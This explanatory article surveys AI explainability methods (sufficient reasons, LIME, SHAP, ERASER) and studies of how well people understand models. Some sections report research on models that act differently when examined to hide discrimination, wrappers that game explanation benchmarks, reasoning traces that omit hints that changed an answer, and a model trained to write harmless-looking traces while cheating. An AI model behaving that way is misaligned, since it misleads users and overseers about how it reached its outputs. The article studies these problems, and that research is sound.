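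The method gave short rules for a model that predicted whether loans from the Lending Club website would be good or bad. A FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one applicant, the anchor for a good loan was a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. In a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor included being male and being black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

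They also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what models would do, answering only when they were very confident. After seeing one anchor for a model that predicted incomes, students were right in every prediction they made, but they made predictions for only 43% of cases. Students who saw one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases and were right in 68% of them. But on the rearrest model both groups were right about 98% of the time after one explanation, and on the income model students using LIME were slightly more accurate after two. Anchors more consistently helped people see when an explanation didn't apply, as one would expect of a rule that comes with its own conditions.

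Anchors become long when a case is close to the model's dividing line. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his file altered the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation. He can learn from it that his case was borderline, but very little about the model's predictions for other people. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

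### Scores for highlighted text

For models that read text, researchers often use a cheaper test. An explanation here is usually a rationale, meaning a passage from the input that supports the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven sets of text tasks with rationales marked by people, and proposed two scores for the rationales that models produce. If *m*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer given the whole text *x*, and *r* is the rationale, then:

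- Sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*). A low score is good, because it means the rationale alone leaves the model about as confident as before.
- Comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*). A high score is good, because it means the model loses confidence when the rationale is gone.

The loan example shows why both measures are needed. Suppose the lender cites only the missed payments, and a refusal counts as confidence 1 and an approval as 0. The missed payments alone still produce a refusal, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result for this model. But replacing them with a clean record also produces a refusal, because of the low income, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a bad result. Citing both facts leaves sufficiency at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 1. Only comprehensiveness reveals that the first explanation left out the low income, an omission that would have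 misled the applicant.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words by importance. On film reviews, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, while random rankings had 0.06 and 0.33. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that people often read as importance. Rankings based on them agreed better than LIME's with the passages people had marked, but were less comprehensive. A passage that looks right to a person may therefore not be the one that influenced the model's output.

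These scores are much weaker than a logical guarantee because they test only deletion, whereas a sufficient reason must guarantee the output under every alteration to the rest of the input. Models also rarely read texts with most of the words missing, so a model's confidence may shift just because the input is strange. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this with a wrapper that detects cut-down texts and changes the model's behaviour only on those. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.09 to 0.73, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.4. Developers who know how an evaluator will compute the scores can therefore improve them without improving the explanations.

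### How far exact methods reach

The drop-one-fact procedure needs only one check per fact, but each check has to cover every way the dropped facts could vary. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Programs called verifiers can often complete a check without trying every combination, but the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so the time needed can still grow very quickly. Finding the shortest reason is even harder, because the number of checks can grow exponentially.

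In 2018 Ignatiev and colleagues tested the procedure on small neural networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. For tables with 9 to 32 facts per case, the procedure usually found a minimal reason in a fraction of a second, and these reasons contained about 60% of the facts on average. The shortest reasons contained about 53%, but for three of the twelve datasets the search didn't finish within half an hour. On images of handwritten digits, finding a minimal reason took about 53 seconds, and the reason contained 64% of the 784 pixels. The search didn't find a shortest reason for any image within an hour.

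Recent methods handle larger networks by approximating. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many pixels at once instead of testing them one by one. This is risky because it can be safe to drop either of two facts but not both, as with the refused applicant's income and payments. The method therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of everything it drops. This limit may overstate the effect, so a reason may contain pixels it doesn't need, but the guarantee still holds. *FAME* produced the first such reasons for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The guarantee covers only changes within a set range around the original image, so it doesn't cover replacing the background entirely.

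Another approach is to choose a model whose structure makes the search easy. A neural additive model learns a separate contribution from each fact and adds them up, much like the loan table. The refused applicant has 3 points, so the refusal stands as long as the dropped facts could add no more than 3. The job and the home already have full marks and could add nothing, while the income and the payments could add 3 each. One can therefore drop the job, the home and either the income or the payments. Dropping facts in order of how much they could add, smallest first, always leads to a shortest reason, so there is no need to try combinations.

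In a purely additive model, the number of checks needed to find a shortest reason grows only in proportion to the number of facts. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that if the model lets facts interact, for example by counting a steady job only when the payment record is clean, the search can become as hard as for neural networks in general, even if each interaction involves only a few facts. The search can be made efficient again by limiting how much the interactions overlap, or by requiring a stricter guarantee that is easier to check but may need more facts. On nine benchmarks, their methods found much smaller reasons than standard algorithms did, often in less time, for models more accurate than purely additive ones. Verifiers still can't handle the largest current networks, so nobody can yet give a guarantee of this kind for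 a chatbot's answer.

### Correct reasons that don't help

Some problems with sufficient reasons would remain even with faster computers. Shih and colleagues trained a model to guess the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its classification of one Republican had 30 minimal sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Someone has to choose which of the 30 to present. When Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same records, they found reasons of three to five votes for the same congressman. So the length of a reason depends on the model as well as the person.

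A correct reason may also mean nothing to its reader. On the digit images, Ignatiev and colleagues tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and the procedure tended to drop the top of the digit and keep the bottom. They admit that the result gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) raises the same problem with pixels and states its guarantees in terms of learned visual concepts instead. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) also uses concepts, and looks for the smallest set that preserves a classification, or that changes it when erased. These reasons should be easier to read if the concepts mean the same thing to a person as they do in the model.

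Sufficient reasons are also undefined when someone supplies only part of the input, as *ReasonX* (2026) points out, because different ways of filling in the rest may give different outputs. For example, someone thinking of applying for a loan may know their income and payment record but be about to change jobs and sell their home. There may be no single output to explain, so they need to know which combinations of circumstances would get the loan approved.

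A sufficient reason guarantees the model's output but doesn't show that the output is correct. Darwiche and Hirth proved that every decision of a yes-or-no model has at least one sufficient reason, whether the model is good or bad. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a system that answered questions about a photograph of a dog. The word "What" alone was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave that answer both when asked what animal was in the picture and when asked what floor was in it.

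## Must an explanation describe how the system really reached its output?

A sufficient reason can be true of a model's outputs without describing the steps that produce them. People usually expect an explanation to describe those steps. An applicant who reads "We refused your loan because of your income and payment history" takes it as a report of what happened. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

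An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose developers train a program to explain a model's decisions by showing it explanations that people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing in the training connects them to how the model reached its decisions. Such a program could have written the lender's letter even if the model had really used the applicant's postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing story for the model's reasoning.

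They argue that people's opinions can't measure an explanation's faithfulness, because judging it requires knowing how the model worked, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would decide better because the odd highlights would make them distrust the wrong answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model worked.

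### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is designed to be faithful to the model only near the case it explains. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input with some parts removed and runs the model on each. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights are the explanation.

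LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* matches the original model *f*, π gives more weight to altered copies close to the original input, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of words.

An example in the LIME paper, "Why Should I Trust You?", shows why faithfulness matters. A model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A merely plausible explanation would have pointed to religious vocabulary and hidden the fault.

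The refused applicant's case is harder for LIME. Suppose it tries all sixteen kinds of applicant, counts them equally, and treats approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The best-fitting sum gives −3/8 each to the low income and the missed payments, and +1/8 each to the job and the home. The low income gets −3/8 because the model approves three of the eight kinds of applicant with a high income and none of the eight with a low one.

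If LIME instead gives nearly all the weight to applicants who differ from this one in at most one fact, all of whom the lender refuses, the four numbers shrink to almost zero. So the choice of neighbourhood determines whether low income looks like a main reason or looks irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may not be faithful if the model behaves unevenly even close to the case, and they suggest telling users how well the sum fits. With all sixteen kinds of applicant counted equally, the sum fits poorly here, since it gives this applicant a −1/16 chance of approval, which is impossible.

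### Averaging over every order

SHAP avoids that mismatch by making its numbers add up to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the facts about the applicant are the players. One starts with no facts known, adds them one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. The change depends on which facts came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

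φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φ(*i*) is the number assigned to fact *i*, *n* is the number of facts, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when one knows only the facts in the set *S*. The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

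For the loan, let *v* be the chance of approval when each unknown fact is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. With nothing known, the chance is 3/16, because the model approves three of the sixteen kinds of applicant. Four facts have 24 possible orders, and the effect of adding the low income depends on its place:

| Place of the low income | Number of orders | Fall in the chance of approval |
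|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3/16 |
| After the job, the home or both, but before the missed payments | 6 | 1/4 |
| After the missed payments | 12 | 0 |

The average fall over the 24 orders is 7/64, so the low income gets −7/64. The missed payments have the same effect in the model, so they also get −7/64. The steady job raises the chance from 3/16 to 1/4 if it comes first and has no effect in any other position, so it gets +1/64. The home gets +1/64 for the same reason, although it is worth only half as many points as the job. The four numbers add up to −12/64, or −3/16, which equals the fall from 3/16 to 0.

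These numbers are correct, but they don't show the applicant that both faults need fixing. Suppose two simpler lenders look only at income and payments. One requires both to be good, and for an applicant who fails on both, SHAP assigns −1/8 to each. The other requires only one to be good, and for the same applicant SHAP assigns −3/8 to each. Either way, a chart would show two equal negative bars, and the applicant couldn't tell from them whether fixing one fault would be enough.

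Lundberg and Lee proved that, for explanations that add up a number for each fact, only this formula has three desirable properties. Two of these are that the numbers sum to the model's output and that a fact's number never decreases when the model changes to give that fact more effect. But the proof doesn't determine what to assume about a fact that isn't known. If most applicants had clean payment records, the chance of approval with nothing known would be higher than 3/16, and the numbers for the four facts would add up to a larger fall.

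### Different methods, different answers

For the same low income, LIME's −3/8 is a slope and SHAP's −7/64 is a share of a total, so the two don't contradict each other. Practitioners see more troubling differences. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often met explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

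Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For a model that used only seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the facts in largely opposite orders. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who work with such tools, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

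Later researchers tried to remove the disagreement or account for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. This reduces confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods are designed to calculate the same quantity, which they often aren't. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences to how methods treat facts that act in combination and facts that tend to occur together. It divides the cases into regions where those effects are small, so the methods agree within each region.

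*XALIGN* (2026), which covers weather and German credit data, reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME still don't always agree on the direction of a feature's effect. Random sampling adds further variation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's numbers for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

### Hiding what a model uses

A lender could also conceal discrimination by using a system that behaves differently when it is being explained. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. An altered loan file might describe a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones. Their system used a discriminatory model for inputs that looked real and a harmless one for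 those that looked altered.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory model used only gender, while the harmless one used loan payments as a share of income. In other tests, the discriminatory model used only race. The researchers report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify gender or race as important. The explanations reflected the harmless model, which was not used to decide real cases.

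Defences have improved since then, but the standard tools remain vulnerable. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a method that resists this attack. LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 5% of cases in only one of its ten experiments. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a company can hide unfairness from an auditor who relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model, even when the model's predictions are public.

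### Planting a hint

A language model can explain its own answer in a reasoning trace. Researchers can't directly observe what caused the answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the trace mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the trace mentions the hint.

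The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the traces gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025), Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

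Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models whose developers had published the weights, the newest from early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted almost nothing. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

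| What the hint claimed | Share of switches acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists it as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his scoring was more generous. Scoring the same traces a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The newer figures are therefore not a measure of progress since 2025.

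Young also found that final answers mentioned the hint much less often than traces did. This finding matters more to ordinary users, who may see only the answer. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Researchers also find unfaithful explanations without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model might answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. In another case that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits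 and carrying the one.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with false ones. A trace that leaves out the hint may still be true in everything it says. Suppose a language model reads the refused applicant's file, which includes a note that a senior officer favours refusal. A trace that mentions only the applicant's low income is incomplete if the income and the note both influenced the answer, and false if the income had no influence.

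They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings and for as many as 60% in one, so the models had been using at least some of the traces they wrote. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a trace that never mentions the hint.

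Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was a data tag or a visual mark. They interpret the rise with more attempts as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. That seems a fair diagnosis, but it does little to help someone who receives one explanation and cannot know that another attempt would have mentioned the real influence.

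A model may also switch answers by chance rather than because of a hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models hints towards the right answer on problems they had got wrong, and collected the cases where they switched without mentioning the hint. The models solved 59% of those problems on a single fresh attempt with no hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by hinting at wrong answers to questions the model otherwise gets right. It also uses open-ended questions, so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

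Barez and colleagues grant that hint tests can overstate the problem, but still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning traces, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the traces being faithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. The hint tests show that such papers need evidence of faithfulness for the task at hand, not that the papers are wrong. That evidence may itself be uncertain. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues report in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially.

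Reasoning traces are probably more faithful on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On an easy problem, a model may have reached its answer long before the trace ends.

### Models that are readable by design

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The lender's points table is both the model and its explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

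Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting claims that a model is interpretable without testing them. Attention weights once seemed to show how language models reached their outputs, but later studies cast doubt on whether they did. The warning applies less to a short points table, which anyone can check by hand, than to a neural network that its designers call interpretable.

Rudin's argument is hardest to apply to language models, because nobody has built a points table that can generate text as they do. Barez and colleagues report some promise in training networks with far fewer internal connections, which makes their workings easier to follow. But these networks perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and matching an ordinary model would take a much larger network than is now practical. Even then, a readable network could write a misleading trace, though researchers would be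 better able to catch it.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think that explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one is paradoxical. If the second model were completely faithful, they say, the first would no longer be opaque. If it isn't, users get an explanation that is unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown. But an explanation can be faithful about one decision without reproducing the whole model, so the argument is weaker than it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg, who don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, and to say when that is enough to be useful.

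### Checking the output instead

Afroogh and colleagues would focus on verification, with qualified experts testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. For a single output, this can make it unimportant whether the explanation is faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but a reader who follows the steps it gave can confirm that the answer is 95. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use the justification to check the diagnosis.

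They also warn that the doctor may come to trust the model too much, and that the textbook account could hide a systematic error that shows up only when someone examines how the model really reached the diagnosis. The model that sorted religious posts was right 94% of the time, so anyone checking its answers one by one would mostly have been reassured. Its reliance on "Posting" would have become a problem as soon as someone used the model on text from elsewhere.

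Barez and colleagues argue for holding machines to a higher standard than people, who also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often use a model's reasoning traces without any such check. Training can also make traces more misleading. In one experiment they cite, developers rewarded a model for traces that looked harmless, and it learned to produce them while still cheating at its task. But even an incomplete trace can help people monitor a model if it reveals some of the misconduct, and people have caught models cheating by reading their traces.

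How far checking can replace faithfulness also depends on the decision. An officer can confirm that the refused applicant missed payments, but nobody can observe whether this applicant would have repaid the loan. Discrimination is even harder to find by checking individual decisions. A lender that secretly counts gender may refuse many women who also have low incomes or missed payments, so each refusal will look justified by itself. To find the pattern, an auditor needs either an explanation faithful enough to reveal the use of gender or access to the model and its record of real decisions.

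## How can we tell whether someone has understood a system?

Even an explanation that is faithful to the model can leave its reader with a wrong idea of how the model works. The easiest check is to ask readers how well they understand, and researchers often do. The answers are weak evidence, because people tend to believe they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it.

### Asking people

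The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell.

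People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Training in a subject doesn't necessarily prevent this. In later work that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. A loan officer might therefore be more likely than an applicant to overestimate how well they understand credit scores.

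One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. An officer who enters files into the scoring software every day could easily make the same mistake and think they know how it produces the score.

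However, part of the fall in ratings may be a general loss of confidence, so its size is not an exact measure of what someone doesn't understand. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a loan website, where a model used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. The website shaded each fact red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, using SHAP values. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people did the study with a moderator present and 107 did it online, and both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7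 after each stage:

| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The questions were hard, since six of them required choosing the correct risk band from five, but a rating of 4 was supposed to mean understanding which facts mattered more than others.

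The moderated group provides better evidence for the illusion, because its ratings fell as soon as people tried to write an explanation. The online group's ratings fell significantly only after people saw their test results, and anyone might rate themselves lower after a bad mark. The online group had also spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with nearly ten in the moderated group. Still, the explanations had raised the online group's confidence before the test.

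### Asking people to predict

A better check is simulatability, which is how well a person who has the explanation can predict what the system will do. In forward simulation, the person sees a new case and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output would change if part of the input changed.

Suppose a tester uses forward simulation, asking someone to predict the loan model's decision once for each of the sixteen kinds of applicant. The model refuses thirteen of them, so someone who has learned nothing and always answers "refused" gets 81% right. The raw percentage is therefore a poor measure of understanding. The tester could include equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or compare the result with the results of people who saw no explanation. Asking for the score instead of the decision would also help. Someone who guesses 5 points for the refused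 applicant, who has 3, is out by 2, and the average error over many applicants shows how well they know the table.

To test counterfactual simulation, the tester could take each kind of applicant and ask whether changing each of the four facts in turn would change the decision, without revealing the original decision. That makes 64 questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for 16 of them. Someone who always answers "no" gets 75% right.

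The two tests can give different results for the same person. Someone who believes the simplified rule from earlier, that a high income and a clean record are always enough, is wrong about only one kind of applicant and scores 94% on the forward questions. But eight of the counterfactual questions start or end with that kind of applicant, and the person gets all eight wrong, scoring 87.5% on that test.

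Counterfactual questions can also be closer to what the person needs to know. The refused applicant already knows the decision in their own case, so predicting it does not show that they understand the system. If they have misread the attribution as listing two separate remedies, they will answer a counterfactual question by saying that a high income alone would bring approval, and the tester will see the mistake.

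A tester should also ask about what the explanation leaves out. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), Xuan, Sokol and colleagues report that lay people often wrongly read a counterfactual as showing which facts matter most. An applicant told that a high income and a clean record would have brought approval may conclude that their job doesn't count. Xuan and colleagues propose pairing a counterfactual with a feature attribution so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other, but they haven't yet tested this on users.

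### Learning an admissions algorithm

People can often predict a model's output from what they already know about the subject. Most people would guess that a lender prefers high incomes, even without an explanation. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) worked around this problem in a study of an algorithm for graduate school admissions. The researchers hid the names of three of the fifteen facts about each student, so participants had to work out from the algorithm's behaviour whether a higher value of "Unnamed Attribute 1" helped or hurt an applicant's chances.

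The algorithm added up weighted facts, much like the loan table, and placed each student in one of four groups from strong reject to strong accept. The 199 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, each used one of five web pages. A "white-box" page showed how the weighted facts added up to the decision, while a "black-box" page showed only the facts and the decision. Both had a static version with a fixed set of students and an interactive version in which people could change the facts and see the resulting decision. The fifth page, used by the control group, showed only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

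Everyone then answered twelve questions. Three were about the unnamed facts, four about which change would most help an applicant, and five about the decisions themselves. The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers, and the other groups compared with it as follows:

| Page | Extra correct answers | Change in self-rated understanding (7-point scale) | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | 2.87 | 0.69 | 7.07 |
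| Black-box, interactive | 2.31 | 0.64 | 5.23 |
| White-box, static | 1.34 | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| Black-box, static | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.06 |

All the differences for the interactive pages were statistically significant, whereas for the static pages only the gain of 1.34 correct answers was. Cheng and colleagues write that all four pages significantly improved understanding, but their figures don't support this for the static black-box page. The best group got only about 7.5 of the twelve questions right. People also spent longer on the interactive pages, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra time rather than the design.

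Showing people the algorithm's inner workings helped them answer about one more question correctly, but it did not make them feel that they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made the algorithm's complexity visible, so people underestimated how well they understood it. Chromik's participants made the opposite error. Self-ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high, and a designer who relied on them would have seen no benefit from the white-box pages.

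None of the four pages significantly changed how much people said they trusted the algorithm. Some participants explained that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, which more information about its weights would not change.

### A clear model and a strange apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether being able to predict a model helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people saw its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

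In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model. As the researchers expected, people who saw the formula of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model and didn't see its formula.

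The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, typical of the whole United States. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price for it, but the people who saw the formula made estimates further from the actual price.

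This is surprising, because the formula was exactly what someone would need to find the fault. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think it gave people so much to look at that they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. Their later experiments support this. When people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw it in the first two experiments. And when the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

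Showing people the formula did not always make the model easier to predict. People who saw all eight facts and their weights were worse at guessing the model's output than the other groups, including those who saw no formula. Eight weights are apparently too many for most people to add up in their heads. So a developer can't assume that people who can read a model can also predict its output.

### Explanations from language models

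A language model has no short formula that readers can inspect, but they can still use its written explanations to predict its answers to related questions. Chen and colleagues proposed testing explanations this way in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the models of the time, including GPT-4, often failed this test, and that more plausible explanations did no better.

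The same test would work on a language model that handles loan files. If the model refuses an applicant and cites only missed payments, a reader will probably expect it to approve the same file with no missed payments. The tester can submit that file to check. Results from 2023 are weak evidence of how today's models would do, but the method can be used on any model.

Asking readers to predict a model's answers tests their understanding only if they use its explanation to make the predictions. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* warns that people tend to fill gaps in a language model's explanation with their own knowledge. Someone who knows that penguins can't fly may predict that the model will say so too, whatever explanation it gave about birds. To test understanding fairly, researchers therefore have to ask readers what follows from the explanation, or compare their predictions with those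 of people who never saw it.

Chatbots may also worsen the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people can come to feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

### Measuring the feeling properly

Self-ratings are unreliable, but Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, argue for collecting them more carefully and comparing them with a test. They cut 60 candidate statements down to six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether someone has seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can tell what it will do. The difference between the first two matters because more examples would help someone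 who has seen too few, but not someone whose system answers at random.

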